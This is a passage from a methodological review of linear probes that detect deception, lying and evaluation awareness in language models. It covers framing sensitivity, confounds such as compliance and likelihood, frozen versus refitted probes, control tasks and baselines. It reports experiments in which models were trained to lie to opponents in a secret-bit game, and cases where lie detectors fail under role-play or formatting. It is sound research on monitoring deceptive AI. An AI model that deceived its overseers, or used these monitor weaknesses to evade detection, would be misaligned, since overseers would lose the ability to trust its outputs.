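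The directions depended heavily on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, using separate halves of the task items, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. A researcher who checked stability by resampling items would therefore have found it almost perfect. But two directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures come from ten models in four families. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing.

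The 0.9995 partly reflects the design, because with a fixed framing and shared task text, a single item recovers nearly the whole direction. The items in a contrast set from an earlier study by Manek differ more in wording, and a direction from one of them had a cosine of only 0.14.

The scores also barely distinguished the models. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, differences among the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The generalizability coefficient for a study with one framing pair was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the same number of items would raise it to 0.541, because the interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item.

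This instability affects conclusions about how the score changes with model size. With the overseer framing for evaluation and the midway-through-a-job framing for deployment, the score rose from 0.170 in the smallest model to 0.217 in the largest, and its correlation with log model size was +0.94. With the private chat framing for deployment instead, the score fell from 0.242 to 0.188, and the correlation was −0.82. Of the 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave a positive trend and 15 a negative one. Two earlier studies had reported trends of opposite sign, and both results lie within the range that Noël obtained by changing the wording.

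A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël estimated each framing pair's trend separately on two halves of the test items. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the shorter test. Each framing pair therefore produces its own trend fairly dependably. This is more troubling than random error because repeating the study with the same prompts would seem to confirm the result.

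Noël also tested how much of the score depends on information about evaluation. The direction from Manek's contrast set of 204 questions is an average of paired differences. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random, which keeps the text and the procedure but destroys the direction's meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, for two reasons. First, the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign of the separation, so even a meaningless direction gets more than zero. Second, the 400 test prompts contrast synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words can separate the two with an AUROC of 0.993.

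These results don't show that models fail to represent being evaluated, and Noël doesn't claim they do. The exact figures are uncertain because the variance estimates rest on four related models. Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, and the model's share of the variance was 3.2% on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo-2. The coefficient reached 0.26 on OLMo-2, much higher than 0.018 but still far below the conventional standard of 0.80. In all three families the framing interaction was larger than the item interaction, but the trend with size was positive in some and negative in others.

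The coefficient applies to comparisons between models. When a probe sorts one model's responses, those responses are the objects of measurement, so a researcher would have to estimate all the variances again. The cosine of 0.37 is a problem in either case, because a second researcher following the same recipe in the same model would usually get a substantially different direction.

### Cosine, correlation and transfer

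The importance of a difference in direction between two probes depends on how it changes their scores. Researchers report agreement between probes in three ways: the cosine between their directions, the correlation between their scores on the same responses, and the AUROC of each probe on the other's test set, known as transfer. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about how far two probes agree.

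The cosine is the easiest to compute because it needs no test data, but it depends on how each coordinate of the activations is scaled. A few coordinates are often far larger than the rest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared directions in a base model with those in a model trained from it, and found raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 across different splits of the same data, because a few large coordinates dominated the result. It corrected for this by dividing both models' activations by the same set of standard deviations before comparing them.

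Even in sensible units, the cosine ignores how activations actually vary. Let w₁ and w₂ be the directions of two probes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how each pair of numbers in the activation varies together across the test responses. The constant b in each probe's score has no effect on a correlation. The covariance of the two scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, and their variances are w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂, so:

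corr = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Probe 1's score is the first number, so w₁ = (1, 0), and probe 2's score is the second, so w₂ = (0, 1). The directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the covariance of the scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂ = 0.8, and both scores have variance 1, so their correlation is also 0.8.

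Two probes can also have similar directions but perfectly negatively correlated scores. The directions w₁ = (10, 1) and w₂ = (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the activations for different responses vary only in the second coordinate, the scores correlate at −1, because the first coordinate adds the same constant to every score.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested both measures on probes for truth. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added lies told to please a user, honesty benchmarks, and an "expectation-inverted" set in which the prompt asks for dishonesty, so that a true statement counts as the lie. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one dataset to another, while the formula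 above, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98%. The probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts even though the cosine between the two directions was close to 0. The Mahalanobis cosine's close fit makes sense because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates a test set well, any probe whose scores correlate closely with its scores should do so too.

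Transfer adds labels to the comparison, and with them a further ambiguity. Suppose two probes score two truthful answers and two lies:

| Response | Probe 1 | Probe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer A | 0 | 1 |
| Truthful answer B | 1 | 0 |
| Lie A | 10 | 11 |
| Lie B | 11 | 10 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1, and their scores correlate at 0.98 overall. But the correlation is −1 among the truthful answers and −1 among the lies, so the probes agree only on the label. A strong positive correlation within each group would mean that they share something beyond the label, which might be the degree of dishonesty or a rival property such as answer length. The correlation within each group is therefore worth reporting alongside the overall one.

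### When transfer fails

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from poor transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on seven datasets, from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's data, but most other pairs transferred poorly, and most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5. They concluded that each task has its own geometry of truth.

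Ying and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow. In their data, probes for the five kinds of truth were close to chance on lies told to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but one probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. So a shared direction existed, and training on a single dataset had failed to find it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap for deception. A probe trained on one source dataset had AUROCs of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three targets. New probes trained on the targets, and restricted to the same 100 dimensions, reached between 0.87 and 0.95, which shows that those dimensions contained the information but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for it.

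Both replies weaken the case for separate constructs but do little to support a single one. Suppose the first number in an activation marks lies about trivia, the second marks lies about arithmetic, and each stays constant on the other's data. The direction (1, 1) separates lies from truths on both datasets, though it is only the sum of two unrelated detectors. A model with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for such sums. Azizian and colleagues found some evidence of this. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, to explain why the directions that detected truth most generally were not the ones that steered the model best.

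A harder test is to train a probe on every dataset except one and test it on the one left out. The probe should mostly succeed there if it measures a shared construct, and fail if it is a sum of unrelated detectors. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance fell substantially on every dataset. Their probes were for correct answers, not lies, so this result doesn't rule out a model having a single representation of lying.

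A probe with a transfer AUROC well below 0.5 is related to the target labels, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of its score would turn an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on different kinds of deception and found an average transfer AUROC of 0.71 in a model with 12 billion parameters and 0.60 in one with 27 billion. Some pairs were well below chance, including one at 0.30 in the larger model. Moving the probes to the best layer for the target data didn't help. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on their expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. In that training set, true statements were labelled as lies, so the probe had probably learned something about truth with the sign reversed. This disagreement comes from the definition of lying, so more data wouldn't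 remove it.

### One construct, several, or a style of prompt

In the largest comparison of deception probes so far, Natarajan and colleagues built 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts used as responses, the tokens the probe reads, and the layer. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These percentages describe variation in probe performance, whereas Noël's 0.8% concerns how much a score depends on the model, but in both results the prompt is the most important choice in building a probe.

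The researchers then compared probes for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffs and forged evidence, along with seven control probes for non-deceptive behavior, such as joking and protecting privacy. They correlated the scores of every pair of probes across all the test responses and found five clusters. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Another six, including those for overt lies and concealment, correlated at 0.52 to 0.90, and three more at 0.58 to 0.74. The probe for counterfeit sources was a cluster by itself, and the seven controls formed the last cluster, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.84.

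These clusters could mean that all the probes measure one construct with varying success, that deception in the model is several constructs, or that the probes share a style of prompt. Natarajan and colleagues favor the second explanation, with fewer than 16 constructs.

| Finding | One construct | Several constructs | Shared prompt style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six probes correlate at 0.84 or more | expected | expected within a construct | expected |
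| The deception probes fall into four groups | expected only if some probes are noisy | expected | possible if the wording also differs between groups |
| Control probes correlate with one another | no reason for it | no reason for it | expected |
| Controls and deception probes form separate clusters | expected | expected | possible if the two kinds of prompt are worded differently |

The control cluster is the most informative because its probes correlated at 0.47 to 0.84, even though joking, hallucinating and protecting privacy have little in common. The researchers take the cluster's separateness as a sign that the deception directions are meaningful. But one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the deception and control prompts in response to a single request, and every pair contrasts a plain instruction with a more unusual one. If that is enough to produce these correlations among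 unrelated behaviors, correlations of the same size among deception probes are weak evidence of a shared construct. The cluster at 0.84 to 0.97 is more convincing because it exceeds this range.

Pooling test responses from ten datasets, which ranged from role-play to straightforward questions, may have raised all the correlations. Two probes that both give higher scores to role-play can correlate across the pooled responses even if they disagree completely within each dataset.

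The case for several constructs also rests on accuracy. The baseline probe, built from the generic honest and deceptive prompts, had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets. The best single probe, which the researchers chose on a separate validation sample, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 deception types separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its result. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still average about 0.75.

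The largest gain is also smaller than it looks. On the benchmark that pressures a model to contradict known facts, the probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, but reversing the baseline probe's scores would have raised it to 0.626.

Chance does not fully explain the differences between the probes. The researchers split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for each of the 16 types. The probe named for the type came in the top three for 8 of them, compared with about 3 by chance, and beat the baseline for 12. So the probes differ in ways that persist, and some of the differences match their names. But for half of the types, the matching probe was not among the three best, which is poor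 support for calling it a bluff probe or a concealment probe.

On this evidence, a single construct measured with noise is the least likely of the three explanations, because noise alone would not make the same probe perform best on both halves of a dataset. Distinguishing several constructs from the effect of a shared prompt style would require probes from other writers and other kinds of data. With enough such probes, a statistical model can estimate separate factors for the trait and the method.

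### Choosing probes that could have disagreed

Agreement is informative only if the probes would probably have disagreed had the label been wrong. This suggests some rules for choosing them.

1. Don't count probes as different because they use different layers, random seeds or sets of simple facts. Natarajan and colleagues found that layers and facts made little difference, so agreement across them is closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

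2. Build each probe from several pairs of prompts, and vary both sides of the pair. Noël estimates that a comparison between models would need about nine or ten pairs, even on fairly generous assumptions. Averaging also helps when comparing responses. If scores from single pairs correlate at 0.4 on average, the mean of nine has a reliability of 9 × 0.4 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 0.86.

3. Use prompts from different writers, and include at least one contrast set that doesn't rely on an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Lies that a model told without being asked to would serve.

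4. Separate the concept from the format of the text. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), earlier work by Devbunova showed that probes trained on benchmark questions against ordinary chat mostly track the format of the prompt. Pairing the examples so that format no longer predicted the context recovered a real signal.

5. Prefer probes with different likely mistakes. A probe from instruction pairs may respond to role-play, and a probe from true and false statements may respond to improbable text. If the two still agree on responses where role-play and improbable text point in opposite directions, neither rival can explain the agreement.

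6. Add control probes in the same style, as well as directions with randomly flipped signs. The deception probes should agree with one another clearly more than they agree with the controls, and more than the controls agree among themselves.

7. Choose the probes, the test responses and the measure of agreement before seeing any results, and then report every pair. The correlations should be computed within each dataset and within each label, since pooled figures can come from differences between datasets or from the label alone.

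## Separating the concept from what travels with it

Probes built from different writers' contrast sets and different kinds of data can agree without measuring the concept. If all the contrast sets contain the same confound, every probe may learn it, and their scores will correlate as well as if they measured the concept. Adding more probes of this kind would make the agreement look stronger without making the label more likely to be right. To distinguish the concept from the confound, a researcher needs cases in which the two predict different scores.

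### Two labels that never differ

*The Truth Was Never Gone* studies the extreme situation, in which the training data contain no such cases. In its game, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit. A user then claims to be an ally or an opponent and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and an opponent the false one. Each trial therefore has two labels, the true bit and the prescribed answer.

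Suppose a researcher wants a truth probe and trains it on ally trials, where the model answers honestly.

1. On every ally trial, the prescribed answer equals the true bit.
2. Training a probe to predict the true bit is therefore the same calculation as training one to predict the prescribed answer. The two probes have the same weights and give every activation the same score.
3. On every opponent trial, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit.
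4. Exchanging the positive and negative labels reverses the outcome of every comparison between a positive case and a negative one, so an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a.
5. On opponent trials, the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore sum to exactly 1.

For example, suppose the true bit is 1 on two opponent trials, which score 1 and 3, and 0 on two others, which score 2 and 4. The first pair scores higher in only one of the four comparisons between the pairs (3 against 2), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is 1 on the second pair, which scores higher in the other three comparisons, so its AUROC is 0.75.

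The paper's term for this complete agreement between labels is perfect aliasing. Someone who calls the probe a truth probe will see an AUROC of 0.25 and may conclude that a deceiving model hides the truth or stops representing it, while someone who calls it a prescribed-answer probe will see 0.75 and conclude that it works. The training data can't show which name is right, and neither can a larger test set of ally trials or ten more probes trained on such trials.

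In the main experiment, reward training taught Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely on every opponent trial. The user's message assigned a letter to each of the two values, and the assignment changed on each trial, so a probe could not succeed by anticipating a particular letter. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on opponent trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still recoverable and the 0.006 was not evidence that the model had lost it.

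When two attributes are perfectly aliased in the training data, a probe may follow either one. Two other models gave opponents the same answer whatever the bit was, and ally-trained probes on these models still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in models where the final-layer probe was reversed, ally-trained probes often reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers. The same labels can produce a probe that looks like a truth probe at one layer and a prescribed-answer probe at another.

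Separating the labels may not explain the whole gain from 0.006 to 1.000, because the probes trained on both kinds of trial had 700 training examples and the ally-trained ones had about 350. Training on both kinds of trial also required labeled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model may not have if nobody has caught it deceiving. Because the prompt stated the bit, the better probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This makes simple copying less likely, but none of the models deceived reliably in that variant.

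### When the labels differ only sometimes

Aliasing is usually partial. In instruction pairs, for example, the instruction label need not match whether the model lied. If half the examples have each instruction, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie, the two agree on this share of examples:

γ = ½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Here d₁ is the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and d₂ is the share under the deceptive one. In the secret-bit game, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of trials under one honest instruction and 68.8% under its deceptive counterpart, so γ was about 0.785. The labels would differ on about 86 of 400 trials. A perfectly obedient model has γ = 1, so no trial can separate the two labels. Researchers can calculate γ before they train any probe and use it to estimate how much data they need. To get 25 trials on which the labels differ, they need about 500 trials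 if γ is 0.95 and about 2,500 if it is 0.99.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained a correct answer because the model had failed to lie as instructed. On Gemma 3 4B, the probe separated real lies from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.998, and failed lies from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe for false answers should have done much worse on the failed lies. This probe responded either to the deceptive instruction or to an intention that the instruction produced. These trials don't show which, because both are present in real lies and failed lies.

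### Freezing the probe

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt, model or stage of training and compare the results. If the AUROC falls, either the activations have changed or the new probe has learned something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* separates these possibilities by comparing refitted probes with a frozen one, whose weights stay fixed after the first fit.

The test used 15 versions of the instruction to deceive opponents, all given to Llama 3.1 8B. The frozen probe came from one version. On the other 14, its AUROCs for truth on opponent trials were between 0.875 and 1.000, while probes refitted to each version's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000. The low AUROCs of some refitted probes are therefore weak evidence that those wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. On one version, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on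 opponent trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Many directions can separate the ally trials, and we can't tell from those trials which directions will still rank truth correctly elsewhere.

When probes trained on the stated-bit game were frozen and applied to the queue version, one model's AUROC fell to 0.282, though refitted probes reached 1.000. Refitting tests whether some direction in the new activations still carries the information, while freezing the probe tests whether the original score still does. Validating a label requires a frozen probe because the label belongs to one particular function, and if the probe's weights change between the tests for likelihood and compliance, no single score has passed both.

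### Probes that share a confound

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applies this kind of test to probes that other groups had built to detect truth, lies or deception. It uses 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. In the shared-prompt version, both answers to each question come after the character's prompt.

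Three smaller test sets each oppose truth to one rival:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and most of the sample answers in the prompt are wrong. By the last question, the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The true answer is 42.
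- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]". Other examples demand parentheses, so the shape of the bracket alone doesn't reveal the label.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the six earlier probes that did well on the original answers and for a new probe the researchers trained.

| Probe's training data | Original answers | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
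|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat (Marks/Bürger) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instruction pairs (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
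| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first column, the six earlier probes look interchangeable. Under the shared prompt, their AUROCs range from 0.328 to 0.901, and the likelihood and persona tests rank them differently again. In the last column, all six score below chance. Although five research groups built them from quite different data, every probe tends to score a badly formatted truth as more dishonest than a well-formatted falsehood. A researcher who only compared the probes with one another on this test would have found that they broadly agreed.

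The drop under the shared prompt might occur only because the model would not normally give the true answer in character. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, which makes the false answer the unusual one. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Unusual text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the score depends on whether likelihood and compliance favor the true answer or the false one.

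The new probe's training data include true and false statements, their negations, and questions where following the system prompt means answering wrongly. For example, the system prompt may be to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data label "Yes" as honest, although "No" follows the instruction and is by far the more probable answer. The Marks/Bürger probe in the first row was trained in almost the same way but without these questions, and it scored 0.105 on compliance. Adding them raised the score to 1.000, even when the training data covered only the original two subjects, cities and translations.

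The new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are weaker evidence than they look, because its designers chose the training data to remove those rivals. The shared-prompt result is more informative, although likelihood and compliance run opposite to truth there too. The average for that result was 0.976, but scores varied somewhat. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt but only 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

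These results do not carry over from one model to another. The Cundy recipe had an AUROC of 0.032 on the compliance test for Llama, 0.989 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 for Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe reached 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Some other attribute must have reversed the probe's ranking. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, and a sincere flat-earther would deny having lied about the shape of the Earth. The Nora test might miss this because it mentions her belief without requiring the model to adopt it.

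### Crossing the concept with a rival

A test set in which the concept and the rival always disagree is not enough either. We can see why by extending the earlier two-score example to aT + cN, where T and N again indicate whether the concept and the rival are present (1) or absent (0).

| Cases in the test | Score with the concept | Score without it | The ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and rival always agree | a + c | 0 | a > −c |
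| Concept and rival always disagree | a | c | a > c |

If a = 0, the score contains only the rival. When c = 1, it passes the first test and fails the second, like an ordinary confounded probe. But when c = −1, it passes the second test perfectly. Klein gives this as the reason for treating conflict cases as a stress test rather than a measure of validity. One of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* behaved much like the c = −1 case. Its direction came from "Yes" and "No" answers to "Are you being deceptive?", and on Llama it had an AUROC of 0.956 on the compliance test but 0.196 on the original answers.

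A probe passes both tests only if a is larger than c in absolute size, but c can still be nearly as large, as when a = 1 and c = 0.9. Measuring c requires changing the rival while holding the concept fixed. Dividing the resulting change in score by a, the gap in score between cases with and without the concept, gives a figure that can be compared across probes.

Klein measured this ratio for probes of opinions about service in restaurant reviews, with opinions about food as the rival. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training data. Klein compared probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best. On Qwen2.5 7B, changing only the opinion of the food in a review moved these probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, swapping the person's gender moved the score by 9% to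 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, even though nearly all of those probes had almost perfect AUROCs.

The training data caused most of this dependence. In product reviews, people refer to themselves about equally often whether they are pleased or not. When Klein sampled the reviews so that first-person wording went with negative opinions 90% of the time, adding or removing that wording typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap. With balanced data, the average shift was at most 8% for first-person wording, negation and gender, although some dependence on food remained in the restaurant reviews. If the rival is known, researchers can therefore often repair a probe by balancing its contrast set. They can also remove the rival's direction before training and choose among the candidate probes by their AUROC on conflict cases. This reduced the shift in every setting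 and lowered average AUROC by at most 0.007.

The edits need checking, because rewriting one attribute can easily change another. Klein used two language models as judges, and both accepted 93% of the gender swaps but only 41% of the food edits. Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the scores by 1% to 6% of the gap, which indicates how much movement comes from editing alone.

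For some concepts, examples of the four combinations have to come from separate sources. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed evaluation and ordinary use with two formats, rigid benchmark questions and casual text. A probe trained the usual way, on benchmark questions against casual user requests, classified 94.5% of user requests rewritten as benchmark questions as evaluations, but none of the casual evaluation prompts. After training on all four combinations, the probe classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the casual evaluation prompts as evaluations.

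The improvement is large, but crossing the concept with one rival can introduce another. All the casual evaluation prompts came from a single collection of dialogues, so the second probe may have learned to recognize that collection. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as an evaluation, even though these benchmarks are evaluations. A stricter design would draw the prompts for each combination from several sources and keep at least one source out of training.

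### Controls that contain no concept

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have achieved much of its accuracy on the real task by memorizing words.

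*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Each word always has the same random label, so activations that identify the word already contain the information the probe needs to predict its label. A high control score may therefore be due as much to the activations as to the probe.

The usual control for a concept probe is to retrain it on shuffled training labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. If the retrained probe still does well, the original result came from label balance or the fitting procedure. But a probe that beats this control may still be detecting a confound, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as to the concept.

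A better control shuffles labels only among examples that match on the rival property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position. The researchers shuffled the labels within each position, so the control probes could still use position but no other link between activations and labels. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. For a lie probe, one could shuffle the labels separately among obedient and disobedient answers. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use obedience, so any advantage the real probe had over it would have to come from something else.

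Content-free controls change the input instead of the labels, keeping the input's form but removing what the probe is supposed to detect. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a probe for malicious instructions shown in on-screen banners to an AI agent operating a computer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in the main test and 0.990 when separating malicious banners from blank ones of the same color and size. But against banners with scrambled text its AUROC was 0.489, so it showed no sign of detecting the text's meaning. The test used only 20 recorded tasks, so it could have missed a small effect.

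*The Truth Was Never Gone* includes a similar control for deception. It inserts responses that never mention the secret bit, so none of them can be a lie about it. Probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when training and test examples shared episodes, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the episodes and the wordings were new. A probe can therefore score high even when no response contains a lie. For mean differences, which involve no training, Noël's randomly flipped signs serve a similar purpose.

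### Setting a score between a floor and a ceiling

Even with good controls, an AUROC of 0.90 means little if a word counter reaches 0.88 on the same data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is what simple inputs, such as short sequences of letters or words, already predict. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The normalized score is:

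U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means that it does as well as possible. Garg applied this measure to the accuracy of published probes for truth. On datasets that compare two numbers, a classifier that saw only the text had an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe accuracy there is almost no evidence about the model's activations. But when Garg trained the same kind of classifier on those datasets and tested it on Spanish-English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. With the ceiling set to 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

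For probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status, the floor was 0.92 to 0.98 and the published accuracies were 0.94 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes. The probes might still be reading a real representation of the user, but data like these can't show that they are.

The ceiling matters when data from two settings differ in quality. In one of Garg's simulations, a probe's score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, although the model was still using about the same share of the available information. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen only from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. Without the ceiling, the lower score could be mistaken for a worse representation. With real language models, researchers usually can't calculate the ceiling. Setting it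 to 1 makes U too low, while underestimating the ceiling or the floor makes U too high.

The baseline a probe must beat depends on which simple inputs the researcher includes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a question's year, subject, length and keywords, and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier given these features. The year matters because many test sets combine easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training ended, so a probe for correct answers can succeed by detecting the date. To address this, the paper's test set also includes obscure older questions that the model gets wrong.

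Garg recommends a series of baselines, or floors, each with more information than the last. For a lie probe, the first might use only the words of the answer, the second might add the prompt, and the third the answer's likelihood and whether it obeys the instruction. If the probe's advantage disappears at the third floor, the known rival explanations are enough to account for its accuracy. A floor far below chance is not a useful baseline. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the text-only classifier fell below an AUROC of 0.5 for the two larger models, which exaggerated the activation probe's advantage.

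### The list of rivals never ends

A critic can always propose one more rival, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows that this is a practical worry. Four combinations of probe and model scored above 0.98 on all three rival tests. Three were the new probe on each of the three models, and these scored between 0.900 and 0.988 under the shared prompt. The fourth, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4, was the only one not designed with these tests in mind, and it scored 0.171 under the same prompt.

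The objection is not decisive, because passing a test also rules out rivals other than the one the test was named after. An unlisted attribute can explain a series of successes only if it favored the true answer in every test. It would have to favor improbable answers in the quiz, answers that Nora rejects, and badly formatted answers in the arithmetic test. Few attributes do all of this, and each new test built on a different principle rules out far more of them than repeating the bracket test with 50 new formats would.

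Some of the attributes that the tests fail to rule out may be harmless. One example is "what the ordinary assistant would say", which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses to define lying. Others, such as agreement with reference works, are harder to dismiss. No test built from checked facts can rule out that attribute, which matters if the probe is meant to catch lies about things nobody has checked.

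Passing tests against a finite list of rivals therefore shows only that, on this model and these kinds of text, the probe's score depends on those rivals by no more than the measured amounts. How much this supports the label depends on who chose the rivals and how. Passing a list written by someone who expects the probe to fail is stronger evidence than passing one written by its builder. At least one test should also resemble the probe's intended use without targeting a particular rival, as the shared character prompt did for role-play, because such a test can expose a rival that nobody has named.

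## Testing the concept by steering and removal

A probe can pass every test against its rivals and still detect information that the model never uses. Steering and removal can test whether the model uses that information. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard, a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

A researcher can test a lie probe by adding its direction to the model's activations and checking whether the model lies more. If it doesn't, the probe may still be detecting lies, because the direction that best detects a construct is usually not the one that best changes it.

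### Filters and patterns

A probe has to respond to the concept while ignoring everything else that makes activations vary. Let Δμ be the mean difference, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. The direction that separates the groups best, relative to the spread within them, is Fisher's linear discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, no other score has a higher AUROC than the probe's. Multiplying the probe's weights w by Σ gives the difference between the group means, Σw = Δμ.

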